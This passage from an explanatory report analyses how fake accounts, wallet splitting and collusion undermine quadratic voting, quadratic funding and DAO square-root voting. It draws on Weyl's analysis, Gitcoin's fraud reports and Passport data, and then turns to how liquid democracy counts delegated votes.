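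A dozen or two accounts are enough if nobody expects the fraud. But if voters know that someone may be cheating, they also know that the result may be close, so each vote is worth more to them and millions of them buy more. The cheat then has to outweigh a total that grows in proportion to the number of voters, N. Weyl finds that the number of accounts, L, must then be of the order of N to the power 2/3, which is about 111,000 for 37 million people, and he speaks of hundreds of thousands. He thinks the authorities could not miss a fraud of that size and would probably notice the small one too, because a dozen or two accounts would have to make conspicuously large purchases.

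Weyl labels these results "claims", meaning that he is at least 90% confident he could prove them but has not written out the proofs. They approximate how quickly L must grow with the electorate, and they depend on how unequal people's stakes are. Most of his guarantees get stronger if there is a limit to how much anybody can care, but the one for an unexpected fraud against a clear majority gets weaker. This is because a cheat with two accounts needs only half the stake, and when nobody cares vastly more than everyone else, many people have half the stake of the most fervent voter. A small, fixed number of accounts may then be enough however large the electorate grows.

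Weyl compares quadratic voting with other schemes that economists have devised for weighing how strongly voters feel, and it does well against them. In the best-known of these, which goes back to William Vickrey, voters report what the outcome is worth to them, and a voter whose report changes the result pays for the loss to everybody else. One fake account is enough to break this rule, because a cheat can report an enormous value from both accounts. Either report would carry the result without the other, so neither changes it, and the cheat wins without paying. Weyl rates both quadratic voting and one person, one vote as moderately robust to fakes and collusion.

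### When fakes bring their own credits

All of this assumes that voters buy votes with their own money. Even with 18 accounts, Weyl's cheat must care enough about the result to spend T²/18. If the organisers instead give each account 100 free voice credits, she pays only for the accounts. She no longer has to care more than anyone else in the state, because a mild preference and a few hundred dollars are enough.

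If 100,000 honest voters each spread 100 credits evenly over ten questions, each has about 3.16 votes per question. On a question heading for a result of 52% to 48%, the margin is 4,000 people, or 12,649 votes. An attacker could overturn it with 1,265 fake accounts that each spend all their credits on that question, which gives them ten votes each. The Cambridge researchers found that getting past an American text-message check costs $0.26, so these accounts would cost $329. Overturning the same margin in an ordinary vote would take 4,001 fake accounts, at a cost of $1,040.

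In Weyl's analysis, the main defence is that honest voters respond to the threat by buying more votes, limited only by what the result is worth to them. This defence is also much weaker here, because voters with a fixed budget can buy more votes on one question only by taking credits from others. If all 100,000 put all their credits on the threatened question, the cheat needs 4,001 fake accounts, as in an ordinary vote, and the honest voters have nothing left for the other nine.

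Free credits are safer than money in one respect, because the number of fakes needed grows in proportion to the electorate, as the honest total does. With ten million voters and the same margin, an attacker would need about 126,000 fakes, far more than Weyl's one to two dozen. Weyl could reasonably assume that nobody would add that many fake names to California's electoral roll, but on a website that asks only for a phone number, that many accounts would cost about $33,000.

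Weyl's reassurance therefore applies to voters who pay with money, and to electorates where an authority keeps the list of voters. It does not apply to an open online vote with equal voice credits, which is how many people now propose to use quadratic voting. Protection in such a vote has to come from whatever makes a second account hard to get.

### Friends instead of fakes

Real people can get some of the same discount by cooperating. Weyl considers a group of M voters who pool their interests. Each member buys the same number of votes, since that is the cheapest way to reach a given total, and takes into account what the votes are worth to the others. The group buys M times as many votes as its members would have bought separately.

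In the worst case, the group consists of the most fervent people on one side, the public suspects nothing and all the members keep their agreement. Three to seven such people could be enough to do real damage in a state the size of California. Weyl concedes that this is "hardly better" than the two who can defeat Vickrey's scheme.

He puts more trust in the difficulty of holding a group together. In an evenly balanced electorate, each member would do better by buying fewer votes than agreed and letting the others pay. The temptation is weaker against a clear majority, because once one member has bought half the votes needed, the other half is well worth its price. Even so, a pact that no member wants to break would need nearly 100 people in his main example, although this requirement adds no protection if there is a limit to how much anybody can care about the outcome. It also helps if the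 public expects collusion. If voters expected the 100 strongest opponents of same-sex marriage to conspire, the expected loss of welfare would be about 0.5%, compared with 0.058% if nobody colluded. It would take roughly a thousand conspirators to cause a serious loss.

With fixed budgets, the same thing can happen when voters trade votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies Optimism, a blockchain network that pays projects for useful work they have already done. Selected voters divide the money, and the first round used quadratic voting. Because Optimism picks the voters, none of them can split a budget among several wallets, but two of them can still trade. Suppose one cares only about project P, the other only about project Q, and each has 100 credits. Voting alone, each gives their own project ten votes. If each puts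 50 credits on P and 50 on Q, both projects get 2 × √50, or about 14.1 votes. Each voter gains a factor of √2, the same as one person gets from splitting a fixed budget between two accounts. A circle of M people with M favourite projects would gain a factor of √M.

Unlike a person with two accounts, trading partners have to rely on each other. If one accepts the other's 50 credits and then spends all 100 of their own on P, P gets 17.1 votes and Q gets only 7.1. Each partner is better off cheating whatever the other does, so a single deal between strangers ought to fail. Yu and colleagues point out that voters who meet repeatedly have more reason to keep their word, and suggest rotating voters. Public ballots also help such deals by making cheating visible.

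Yu and colleagues also simulated 10,000 funding rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. When two voters colluded under quadratic voting, the distribution of money barely changed. The squared changes in the projects' shares came to less than 0.02% of the squared shares. Yu and colleagues conclude that quadratic voting strongly resists manipulation. But two voters are a very small fraction of 133, so the result is weak evidence about what twenty could do.

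### What it costs to open a wallet

When votes depend on token balances, defenders of square-root voting often argue that network fees make splitting tokens across accounts unprofitable. *Concave is the New Linear* calculates whether this is true.

In its model, an attacker has a tokens. She pays p once for setting up the attack and c for every wallet, covering both the transfer and the vote, with all costs counted in tokens. She should fill the wallets equally, because a token adds more votes to an emptier wallet than it takes from a fuller one. With n wallets, each ends up with

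w = (a − p)/n − c

tokens and casts √w votes. That leaves the choice of n. Each wallet uses up w + c tokens, fee included, so the attacker wants the largest possible value of √w/(w + c), the number of votes per token. Very small wallets waste money on fees, and large ones waste it on expensive votes. The best balance is w = c, where each wallet holds exactly as much as it costs to run. Half the budget then goes on fees, and the total is

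(a − p)/(2√c) votes.

Suppose an owner has 10,000 tokens and pays a fee of 0.01 tokens per wallet, with no set-up cost. In a single wallet, the tokens give the owner 100 votes. The table shows what happens as the owner opens more wallets.

| Wallets | Tokens left in each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999.99 | 100 |
| 100 | 99.99 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 9,950 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 30,000 |
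| 500,000 | 0.01 | 50,000 |
| 900,000 | 0.0011 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

Fees limit the gain from splitting to 500 times the votes of an honest owner with the same tokens. More importantly, the attacker's total is proportional to a, so doubling the tokens doubles the votes, as under token-weighted voting, while an owner with a single wallet gets only 1.41 times as many. The square root therefore holds back only the large owners who don't split their tokens.

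Splitting also benefits small owners. By the same formulas, anyone with more than 3c tokens (0.03 here) gets more voting power from two wallets than from one. If everyone split optimally, the DAO would return to one token, one vote, and its members would have spent half their tokens on fees.

Raising the fee helps very little, because the attacker's votes are inversely proportional to the square root of the fee, c. Doubling the fee in the example still leaves her with 35,355 votes. Cutting her back to 100 votes would take a fee of 2,500 tokens per wallet, and then nobody with fewer tokens than that could vote.

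Other curves fail in the same way. If a wallet of some size carries any votes, an attacker can make copies of it. The number of copies she can afford is roughly proportional to her tokens, so her votes grow at least in proportion too. The researchers prove this for any rule based on wallet balances alone, even with fees, set-up costs and minimum balances. Steeper discounts for large owners only increase the gain from splitting. Under a rule that gives each wallet the fourth root of its balance, the owner in the example would have 10 votes with one wallet and about 180,000 by splitting.

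A fee that rises with each additional wallet could stop the attack in principle, but to charge it the DAO would need to know which wallets belong to the same person, and if it knew that, it could simply count people. Refundable deposits tie up the attacker's money without costing her much. Counting only tokens held for a long time stops her only if she hasn't filled the wallets months ahead. The researchers see more promise in combining rules, such as requiring a proposal to pass both a square-root vote and a token-weighted one. The attacker must then own enough tokens to win the second vote as well. This restores the protection of token-weighted voting, but also its main drawback, which is that the largest owners can block whatever they dislike.

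### Replaying fifty DAO votes

To estimate the cost of the attack, the researchers took the ten most recent completed proposals, as of April 2026, from each of five DAOs. Uniswap runs a cryptocurrency exchange, Compound a lending service and ENS a naming system for Ethereum accounts, while Arbitrum and ZKsync are networks that process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum itself. For each proposal, they recounted the ballots as if the DAO had used the square root or another curve, then calculated how much money an attacker would need to match the combined votes of everyone who took part, using the token prices and network fees of the time. The table gives the averages.

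| DAO | Token-weighted voting | Square root | Fourth root |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | $149 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | $97 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | $1,800 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | $970 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | $1,300 |

On Uniswap, the square-root rule makes the attack about 4,000 times cheaper if the attacker splits the money among many wallets. The split attack costs $74,900. The same amount in a single wallet would give the attacker only 1/259 of the votes needed, which by the model's formulas implies that the successful attack uses roughly 130,000 wallets.

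Nobody carried out these attacks, and the figures depend on what the replay holds fixed. Network fees might jump if one person quickly sent transactions from 130,000 wallets. The replay also keeps turnout at its historical level, and a visible attack might bring out more defenders. On average, only about 5% of a DAO's circulating tokens take part in a vote, so many more could. If twenty times as much voting power turned out on Uniswap, the attacker's cost would also rise twentyfold, to about $1.5 million, which is still half a percent of what it takes to match the usual turnout under token-weighted voting. The attack would cost less if the attacker already had some support, because they would only need to make up the difference between the two sides rather than match all the votes cast.

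The study also does not report anyone capturing a DAO by splitting tokens under a square-root rule. The real attacks it cites used other methods. In May 2023, somebody hid a self-destruct routine in a copy of an earlier Tornado Cash proposal and drained funds from the treasury. That November, an attacker accumulated enough of Indexed Finance's tokens to threaten its treasury, and the DAO burned the treasury in self-defence.

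## Quadratic funding at Gitcoin: a field record of fake donors

Quadratic funding, the spending counterpart of quadratic voting, has produced several years of field data on suspected fake accounts. People donate to projects, and a sponsor tops up the donations from a shared pool. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) proposed the rule in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* for things like open-source software, local news and political campaigns, which benefit many people who would each rather let others pay.

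In a quadratic vote, c credits buy √c votes. In quadratic funding, a donation of c dollars counts as √c votes for the project, and the project receives the square of its total votes:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … )².

One donor who gives $100 casts ten votes, so the project gets 10² = $100 and the sponsor adds nothing. A hundred donors who give $1 each cast a hundred votes, so the project gets 100² = $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900.

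The top-up is this large because it has to overcome free riding. Suppose that an extra dollar spent on a piece of shared software is worth two cents to each of its 100 users. Together they would gain $2, but none of them will give a dollar to get two cents back. Under quadratic funding, an extra dollar from donor i raises the project's funding by (Σ√c)/√cᵢ dollars, where Σ√c is the total number of votes. If the 100 users have given equal amounts, that is $100, which is worth $2 to the donor, so she gives. She stops when the next dollar brings her exactly a dollar's worth of benefit. If V′ᵢ is what another dollar of funding is worth to her, that happens when

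V′ᵢ = √cᵢ / Σ√c.

The right-hand side, added up over all donors, equals 1. The project therefore grows to its efficient size, where another dollar is worth one dollar to all its donors together. The proof assumes that donors ignore what the top-ups cost them in taxes, and that the organisers can tell one citizen from another. Somebody with n accounts meets the same condition in each, so her V′ enters the sum n times and the project grows to the size that would be efficient if there were n people like her.

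### One donor posing as twenty

No sponsor can pay unlimited top-ups, so Buterin and colleagues also define a version for a limited budget. With a scaling factor α between 0 and 1, a project receives

α(Σ√c)² + (1 − α)Σc.

The project keeps all its donations and gets a fraction α of the full top-up. Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for software projects in the Ethereum world, shrinks all top-ups by the same factor when they add up to more than the pool (Pasquini, 2020, *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*). In the main categories of two rounds in late 2020, donations used up the pool in less than four days.

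Buterin and colleagues illustrate fraud with an example in which α = 0.1 and one person poses as 20 donors, each giving x dollars to a cause that can pay into her own bank account. She pays 20x, and by their calculation the cause receives 0.1 × (20√x)² = 40x, so she doubles her money. They calculate that she would break even with 1/α, or 10, identities.

The calculation leaves out the second term of the paper's definition. That term adds 0.9 × 20x = 18x, so the fraudster receives 58x. With n identities, her profit is αn(n − 1)x, which is positive for n > 1. The table shows the amounts when each identity gives $1.

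| Identities | Paid in | Paid out in the published example | Paid out with both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $0.10 | $1 |
| 2 | $2 | $0.40 | $2.20 |
| 10 | $10 | $10 | $19 |
| 20 | $20 | $40 | $58 |
| 100 | $100 | $1,000 | $1,090 |

The first row shows that the second term matters to honest donors too, because without it a project with a single donor would lose 90% of the donation. But when the term is included, only the price of an identity keeps a fraudster from profiting. If she pays $0.26 for each account, the US price for getting past a text-message check, she profits with four accounts that give $1 each or two that give $10 each.

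The profit comes from other projects' share of the pool. Suppose two projects each have ten donors who give $1, and the pool holds $90. The full top-up would be 10² − 10 = $90 for each, so α is one half and each gets $45. The owner of the first project now adds ten fake donors who give $1 each. The project's full top-up rises to 20² − 20 = $380, α falls to 0.19, and the first project gets about $73 from the pool while the second gets about $17. The owner gets the $10 back, plus about $28 that would have gone to the second project.

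As with votes based on token balances, a cleverer formula cannot remove the temptation to split into several identities. Joel_m and umarkhaneth prove this for donations in *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, a post on Gitcoin's forum. If a project never gains when a donor splits a donation among fake donors, then merging two donors into one never reduces its top-up. Repeated merging leaves a single donor, who attracts no top-up, so the project had none to begin with.

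Colluders have a reason to cheat each other in quadratic funding, as they do in quadratic voting. Buterin and colleagues describe 100 people who each put $1,000 into a sham project and share the proceeds. With α = 0.1 the project gets $1 million, and each member makes $9,000. A member who secretly gives nothing collects $9,801, which is $801 more. (This calculation omits a term of the funding formula. Including it makes the difference $792.) The group should therefore fall apart unless it can monitor its members and punish cheating. Buterin and colleagues call fraud "simpler and more devastating" than collusion, and say that without controls on fraud quadratic funding "simply cannot get off the ground". They recommend identity checks, audits of small groups that attract a lot of money, and fines much larger than the fraud.

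### Five rounds of flagged donors

Gitcoin has run funding rounds since 2019. The earliest had essentially no defence against fake donors and worked because the sums were small, according to Owocki's *Identity Infrastructure* (2026). In the sixth round, 1,526 donors gave $227,847 and the pool added $175,000, according to the *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*. The twelfth, in December 2021, raised $6.1 million, about half of it from the pool, Gitcoin's *Grants Round 12 Results* (2022) reports. Cheating also became cheaper from round 7, when donors could start using a network with much lower fees than Ethereum's own. Gitcoin's *A Community Based Roadmap for Sybil Detection Across Web 3* (2022) dates the problem of fake donors to that change.

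Gitcoin began looking for suspicious accounts in the same round, with the help of an engineering firm called BlockScience. At first it paid extra so that no project received less than expected because of what it found, and called this expense the "fraud tax". In round 11 the delegates who vote on Gitcoin's decisions ended these payments. From then on, donations from flagged accounts still reached the projects but no longer attracted matching money.

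The next table covers the five rounds from September 2021 to September 2022, with donor and donation figures from Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report*. The last column gives the fraud tax, a measure of how much matching money the flagged accounts would have shifted between projects.

| Round | Flagged donors | Share of all donors | Share of all donations | Value of flagged donations | Effect on payouts |
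|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 853 | 5.1% | 6.6% | not given | $5,787 (0.6%) |
| 12 | 8,100 | 29.7% | 23.8% | $710,139 | not given |
| 13 | 2,071 | 12.4% | 7.8% | $68,060 | not given |
| 14 | 16,073 | 35.9% | 28.0% | $337,143 | $879,000 (25.4%) |
| 15 | 9,176 | 23.1% | 33.5% | $225,380 | $285,000 |

The number of flagged donors is a poor measure of the damage they did. In round 11, they were one donor in twenty and shifted well under 1% of the matching money. In round 14, they were a little over one in three and shifted a quarter of it, or about $2.60 for every dollar they gave. In round 15, they shifted about $1.26 per dollar given. Fake donors can bring a project a great deal of matching money when they concentrate on a few projects, but their effects mostly cancel out when a thousand of them are scattered over hundreds.

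In round 15, removing the flagged donors cost 26 projects more than $1,000 each, while 68 projects gained more than $1,000 and 168 gained between $100 and $1,000. Gitcoin took this as consistent with a few bad actors drawing money away from many projects. Its investigators also found a ring of 33 projects that together had about $250,000 in matching funds.

### How an account came to be flagged

All of these figures depend on the flags, and the *Grants Round 12 Governance Brief* explains how Gitcoin produced them. Paid reviewers judged whether each account in a sample was a fake or duplicate, and a confident judgement either way was final. If no reviewer had looked at an account, Gitcoin used fixed rules written by BlockScience, where one applied. A machine-learning model, trained on the reviewers' judgements and the rules, scored all the other accounts. In round 11 the most useful clues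 were the date on which a donor had joined GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and clusters of accounts sharing an internet address.

Reviewers also estimated how many donors were fake. For round 11, *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 11* (Bernardineli, 2021) put the share at 6.4%, with a 95% interval from 3.6% to 9.3%. By Bernardineli's count, Gitcoin had flagged 5.3% of donors, and he concluded that it was catching about 83% of the fakes. But the 83% is 5.3 divided by 6.4, so it would be the same if half the flags had fallen on honest donors and more than half the fakes had gone undetected.

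In round 14 the same ratio was 162%. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* estimates from the reviewers' work that 9,916 donors, or 22.1%, were fake, give or take 1,300, but Gitcoin had flagged 16,073. Even at the top of that range, reviewers would have judged about 4,800 of the flagged donors, or 30%, to be honest. Gitcoin blamed a cut in the reviewing budget, which had saved $10,000 to $15,000. Reviewers made 12,000 evaluations in round 13 and only 3,000 in round 14, so the model had little new human judgement to learn from and relied on the rules.

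For the same reason, the table cannot show how cheating rose and fell. In round 13 the model judged 9,818 accounts and flagged 53 of them (Bernardineli, 2022, *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 13*). In round 14 it flagged 9,358. Between the two rounds the number of flagged donors rose almost eightfold, while the estimated share of fakes among donors rose 1.6-fold, from 14.1% to 22.1%. Much of the jump in the table comes from a change in the detector. Gitcoin replaced the model again before the end of round 15, so the drop in that round is also hard to interpret.

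Gitcoin's reports also give slightly different shares of flagged accounts, but only because they divide the same number of flagged accounts by different donor totals. The 8,100 accounts flagged in round 12 are 29.7% of 27,260 donors in the later table and 27.9% of 28,987 in *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021). The dollar values are less reliable. For round 11, Bernardineli's donation total is $3.5 million, and the later table's is $1.6 million. The estimated true rate of fake accounts in round 12 is 16.4% or 26.3%, depending on whether it includes accounts that Gitcoin had already disabled.

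Nobody could check the reviewers' judgments either because, as Joel_m and umarkhaneth put it, "there is no answer sheet". Gitcoin acknowledges that two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same account. In one case, a reviewer who read Chinese saw that a donor's GitHub profile was gibberish, which a colleague might have mistaken for a foreign language. The 6.4% is therefore an estimate of how careful reviewers would have judged every donor, and if the reviewers erred in one direction, the estimate can too.

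### Newcomers who looked like fakes

New donors are the most likely to be wrongly flagged as fake, because a wallet opened last week for one donation looks like a fake. Complaints about this reached a critical point in 2023, after Gitcoin had moved to a new system, lost access to much of the data it had used before, and had to rely mainly on public blockchain records.

After the donations for that year's Beta Round were in, analysts ran more than 20 tests on them. They dropped many of the tests because they had little connection with accounts already under suspicion or seemed to catch too many honest people. One test they kept flagged any wallet with fewer than five transactions. Another flagged lightly used wallets that shared a run of consecutive transactions with another wallet.

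The donor count of WarmOFF, a climate research project with two university professors on its team in Romania, fell from 43 to 11. Its founder protested on Gitcoin's forum that he had brought in 25 to 30 of the donors himself. He said their histories looked alike because they were new to cryptocurrency and had each opened a wallet, bought some through the service he recommended, donated and stopped. Gitcoin's reviewer checked the records again and became more suspicious. Only 2 of the project's 46 donations were in DAI, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar, compared with 40% in the climate round as a whole. WarmOFF had also given its supporters a guide to raising their identity scores, for instance by opening five GitHub repositories. The founder replied that a beginner has no reason to buy two currencies, and that he had written the guide because friends were getting stuck.

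Both stories fit every fact in the exchange. Public transaction records cannot show which is true, so someone would have had to talk to the donors to find out. The reviewer conceded that the five-transaction rule "did likely catch some innocent new users" but kept it because it had helped uncover many more cases of collusion and likely fakes. The project stood to receive about $5,000 in matching instead of $35,000.

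The founder also objected that Gitcoin had told donors what score they needed, then applied a stricter, unannounced test. He asked people to "imagine a world where the laws are kept secret". Gitcoin replied that publishing a threshold mostly helps cheats, who would make a fifth transaction, and still catches beginners who haven't read it. The founder's more awkward question for Gitcoin was why the published check accepted a wallet with one transaction if four weren't enough.

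In a second dispute in the same round, Gitcoin found that one wallet belonging to Mycelia, which works with indigenous communities in Brazil, had sent money to many new wallets that then donated to Mycelia. Mycelia said it had been refunding network fees, which were unusually high at the time, to indigenous people and allies who wanted to support their own campaign. If so, the donors were real and their support may have been sincere, but a donation is much weaker evidence of support when the project pays the donor's costs.

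### Real people farming for tokens

Many suspicious donors wanted free tokens and were not trying to influence matching money. New blockchain projects often reward early supporters with an airdrop of free tokens, which can be worth far more than a small donation. Gitcoin's *Airdrop Farming* defines the practice as donating to get such a reward, with no intention of signalling support for the project. Farming with one account breaks no rule, but giving to the same project from several accounts is a Sybil attack whatever the motive, because the formula counts the extra donors either way. Gitcoin could deal with farmers who used several accounts without much harm, since a flagged farmer's donations still went through and might still earn the tokens.

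The two kinds mix. Gitcoin's *GR13 Governance Brief* reports that in round 13, reviewers found a video encouraging viewers to create extra accounts and donate to get future tokens. By round 14, some people were paying influencers to announce that a project was likely to hand out tokens. The incentive affects honest projects too. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants*, a post from a team that ran similar rounds on another platform, reports that projects promising tokens to donors did better there and on Gitcoin.

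Judging by its help pages, Gitcoin seems to worry most about bots that pick the projects likeliest to issue tokens, because a bot that donated equally to every project would not skew the payouts in the same way. Equal donations still do some harm. Suppose a project with 100 donors of $1 each and another with 10 such donors share a pool of $10,000. The smaller project should get about $90. If ten bots each give $1 to both projects, it gets about $307, because ten extra donors matter much more to a project with ten than to one with a hundred.

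Farmers who use only one account are harder to deal with, since even a perfect identity check would admit them. Owocki says that over half of the more than 17,000 donors in Gitcoin's Citizens Round of June 2023 gave mainly in the hope of receiving tokens, but does not explain how anyone established their motives. These donors gave real money to real projects, but the formula treats each donation as evidence of how much the donor values the project, and theirs reflected the payment they expected.

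Project teams had another reason to donate to projects they didn't care about, which was to get donations in return. Pasquini found that at least 20% of the donations team members made to other projects in rounds 7 and 8 were reciprocated by members of those projects. These could be deals, which are profitable because a new donor attracts matching funds worth more than the donation. They could equally be donations between programmers who use each other's software. Neither case involves fake accounts, so this is collusion at worst.

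Even a small matching pool attracted fake accounts. In July 2023 a pilot on Lens, a social network built on a blockchain, replaced "likes" with small tips that were matched quadratically from a pool of $10,000. Owocki reports that 181 participants made 581 contributions, and that fakes appeared almost immediately, before the organisers could respond. Owocki does not say how many fakes there were or how much money they took, only that the small scale limited the damage.

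### Scoring donors in advance

Removing accounts after a round makes projects' payouts unpredictable, so Gitcoin increasingly tried to assess donors beforehand. It already offered a "trust bonus", which let donors raise the weight of their donations in the matching formula from 50% to as much as 150% by linking accounts from services such as Google or GitHub, or from specialised identity schemes. During round 14, in June 2022, it launched Gitcoin Passport, which combines such links into a score that other organisations can also use. *Closing the gap* describes how Gitcoin used both defences together, with Passport setting the weight of a donation and the detection process removing accounts it classified as fake.

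Gitcoin's fraud team was undecided about the change. Its round 14 brief describes a hypothetical 100 people who want to take part, 20 of them fake. A strict check beforehand might fully admit only 20 and partly admit another 20, because many honest people would not bother with it or could not pass. Detection afterwards might remove 15 accounts, two of them by mistake, leaving 85 participants, seven of them fake. The team asked which outcome was closer to giving power to the many. One reader answered that the 85 was a guess that attackers would keep eroding, and that a clear entry requirement puts more burden on attackers and less on defenders. Another pointed out that such a requirement also favours people with the time to complete it.

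Round 15 was the first real test of Passport, and 20,055 people used one. Gitcoin's *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* found that 58% of the donors it flagged had a Passport, and that donors with a higher trust bonus were not much less likely to be flagged. If all the Passport holders donated, Gitcoin flagged about 27% of them, compared with about 20% of the donors without one. Passport may have attracted cheats, who had more reason than most people to collect the bonus. Almost every holder had linked a Twitter account, but fewer than half of those accounts had more than ten tweets, which is what one would expect if people were buying or creating accounts to order, or if many holders didn't use Twitter.

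The analysis's search for traits that distinguish newcomers from farmers is partly circular. It assumes that farmers tend to share internet addresses and newcomers don't, then reports that the number of shared addresses is a good way to tell them apart.

The check could be a barrier for honest people with little online history. In the 2023 dispute over WarmOFF and Mycelia, another forum member described spending five hours helping a group of teenagers from the Garifuna, a Central American people, set up Passports on their phones. Only eight of them managed to link even one service.

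Joel_m and umarkhaneth later measured how Passport changed the matching in round GG19, in late 2023 (Gitcoin had changed its numbering by then). Compared with having no Passport, scores based on linked accounts moved 9,643 DAI of matching. A newer model, which requires nothing from donors and scores each wallet by its transaction history, would have moved 82,356 DAI. To check whether the money had moved in the right direction, a colleague rated every project's legitimacy from 1 to 5, and the model shifted matching from projects with low ratings to projects with high ones. Joel_m and umarkhaneth call the ratings "hand-wavey", and add that attackers had spent many rounds practising on linked accounts but had not yet had a chance to learn how to fool the model.

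Gitcoin used the model in the rounds that followed, together with cluster matching, which reduces the top-up when a project's donors give in similar patterns. Passport left Gitcoin in 2024, and the company Holonym bought it and renamed it Human Passport. Gitcoin still used it in round GG23 in April 2025. Voters had approved $1.348 million in matching funds for that round under Mathildadv.eth's *GG23 Pre-Ratification Proposal*. Human Passport (2025) describes the round's defences but doesn't report the number of fake donors or their effect on payouts, so it cannot be used to extend the table for rounds 11 to 15. For the next round, GG24, a proposal listed on Goverland, a site that tracks DAO votes, set aside $1,235,000. Part of that round used private voting to make it harder to buy votes.

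Owocki, writing in March 2026, credits Passport with reducing suspicious activity by roughly 60%, and infers that 40% of the "attack surface" remains. The article gives no source for the 60% figure and doesn't specify the round, what counted as suspicious or what the comparison was. The published measurements give the figure little support. Between rounds 14 and 15, as Passport came into use, the share of flagged donors fell by about a third, but the detection model changed at the same time and the share of flagged donations rose from 28% to 33%. In GG19 the linked accounts had little effect on how the money was distributed. Even a well-documented fall of 60% would be ambiguous, because a check can reduce the number of suspicious-looking accounts by discouraging beginners as well as fakes.

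## How liquid democracy passes votes along

Under the quadratic rules, people gain influence over a question by spending more on it. In a liquid democracy, every voter starts with one vote on each question and gains influence only when other voters delegate theirs. Voters can vote, delegate or abstain, and their choice also applies to any votes they have received.

A voter can delegate once for all questions, for a subject such as schools, or for a single question. In LiquidFeedback, the open-source program that Germany's Pirate Party used, a narrower delegation overrides a broader one, and a direct vote overrides any delegation. Brill, Delemazure and colleagues (2021) describe these rules in *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations*.

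Ford (2014), in *Delegative Democracy Revisited*, contrasts delegation with proxy voting in companies, where shareholders often order the proxy to vote yes or no regardless of what comes up at the meeting. A delegate can listen to the debate before deciding, and voters who dislike the decision can take their vote back or choose another delegate before the next decision.

### Counting the votes

To count a ballot, a computer needs one entry per voter: yes, no, the name of a delegate, or nothing. It processes the voters one at a time.

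1. Look up the voter's own entry.
2. If the entry is a yes or a no, add one to the voting weight of the person who made it, and go on to the next voter.
3. If the entry names a delegate, look up the delegate's entry and return to step 2.
4. If the entry is blank, or the chain comes back to somebody already on it, the vote does not count.

The computer then adds up the voting weights on each side. The table shows a vote with ten members.

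| Voter | Entry | Who casts the vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | delegates to B | C |
| B | delegates to C | C |
| C | yes | C |
| D | delegates to C | C |
| E, F, G, H | no | each their own |
| I | delegates to J | nobody |
| J | delegates to I | nobody |

C casts four votes, her own and those of A, B and D, so the result is a 4 to 4 tie. I and J have delegated to each other, so their votes count for neither side.

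A single change can affect several votes. If B decides to vote no, A's chain ends at B instead of C, and the motion fails by 6 to 2. A's vote has changed even though A did nothing and may not have heard that B disagreed with C. If C forgets to vote, four votes disappear and the motion fails by 4 to 0. If J votes yes, I's vote follows and the motion passes by 6 to 4.

The effect of a lost vote depends on the rule for winning. If the motion only needs more yes votes than no votes, the lost votes of I and J count for neither side. If it needs more than half of all ten members, losing their votes has the same effect as counting them as noes.

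### Backups for lost votes

LiquidFeedback ignores cycles like the one between I and J. Absent delegates are probably a bigger problem in practice. Delegates in DAOs take part in only about a third of votes, according to PolicyEd, an educational site run by the Hoover Institution.

One way to fix both problems is to let voters name several delegates in order of preference, as Google did in an internal experiment. Suppose I's first choice is J, who delegates back to I, and I's second choice is C. I's vote can't be cast through J, so it goes to C. J's vote passes through I to C as well, so both votes are counted and the motion passes by 6 to 4.

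When voters name backups, a vote may have several possible routes, and the system needs a rule for choosing one. Brill and colleagues compare several rules and illustrate three of them with a voter whose vote could take any of the routes below. The second column shows, for each step, whether the person passing the vote on gives it to their first choice, second choice and so on.

| Rule | Choices used along the route | Steps |
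|---|---|---|
| Depth-first: at the first step where routes differ, follow the better-ranked choice | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 | 6 |
| Breadth-first: take the shortest route | 1, 1, 3 | 3 |
| MinSum: take the route with the smallest sum of ranks | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 4 |

The depth-first rule sends the vote through six people and ends with somebody's fourth choice. The breadth-first rule keeps the chain short, which matters because the first voter may never have heard of the last one, but it can use a choice that someone ranked very low. MinSum is a compromise between the two. The ranks on the second and third routes both add up to 5 here, and MinSum breaks the tie in favour of the better early choices. The depth-first rule can also send two votes that reach the same person along different routes, which makes it hard for that person to keep track of them. The other two rules keep such votes together.

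### From Miller to Ford

The idea of passing votes along is much older than liquid democracy software. In 1884 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed that a candidate with more votes than he needed for a seat in parliament could pass the surplus to another candidate. As Green-Armytage (2015) recounts in *Direct voting and proxy voting*, Tullock's 1967 version gives each representative as many votes as people who chose him, and anyone may choose themselves. In 1969 the economist James Miller imagined citizens voting on every issue from a computer console at home, or appointing a proxy of their choice. Liquid democracy extends Miller's scheme by letting proxies pass on the votes they hold, according to Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) in *Liquid Democracy*.

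Several people reinvented the idea around 2002, including Bryan Ford, who never tried to publish his draft from that year, *Delegative Democracy* (Ford, 2002). It proposed replacing mass elections with vote transfers that each person chooses, in a structure "founded on real personal and group trust relationships", which need a person at each end.

In 2014, Ford worried that the existing tools relied on a single server that everyone had to trust and gave voters no cryptographic protection against tampering, snooping or coercion. He quoted an old web comment in which a new employee fills in a tax form, a health insurance form, and a form signing over their vote to the chief executive.

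In a 2020 paper on personhood, Ford asks how an online system can guarantee one person, one vote without identifying the voters. Ford argues that digital ID schemes based on ID checks, biometrics or networks of vouching friends all have severe flaws that can leave people excluded, coerced or robbed of their identity. On this view, a liquid democracy has to verify that each participant is one real person but doesn't have to identify them. Ford lists liquid democracy among the uses for the anonymous tokens that people would collect at gatherings.

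### Does delegation lead to better decisions?

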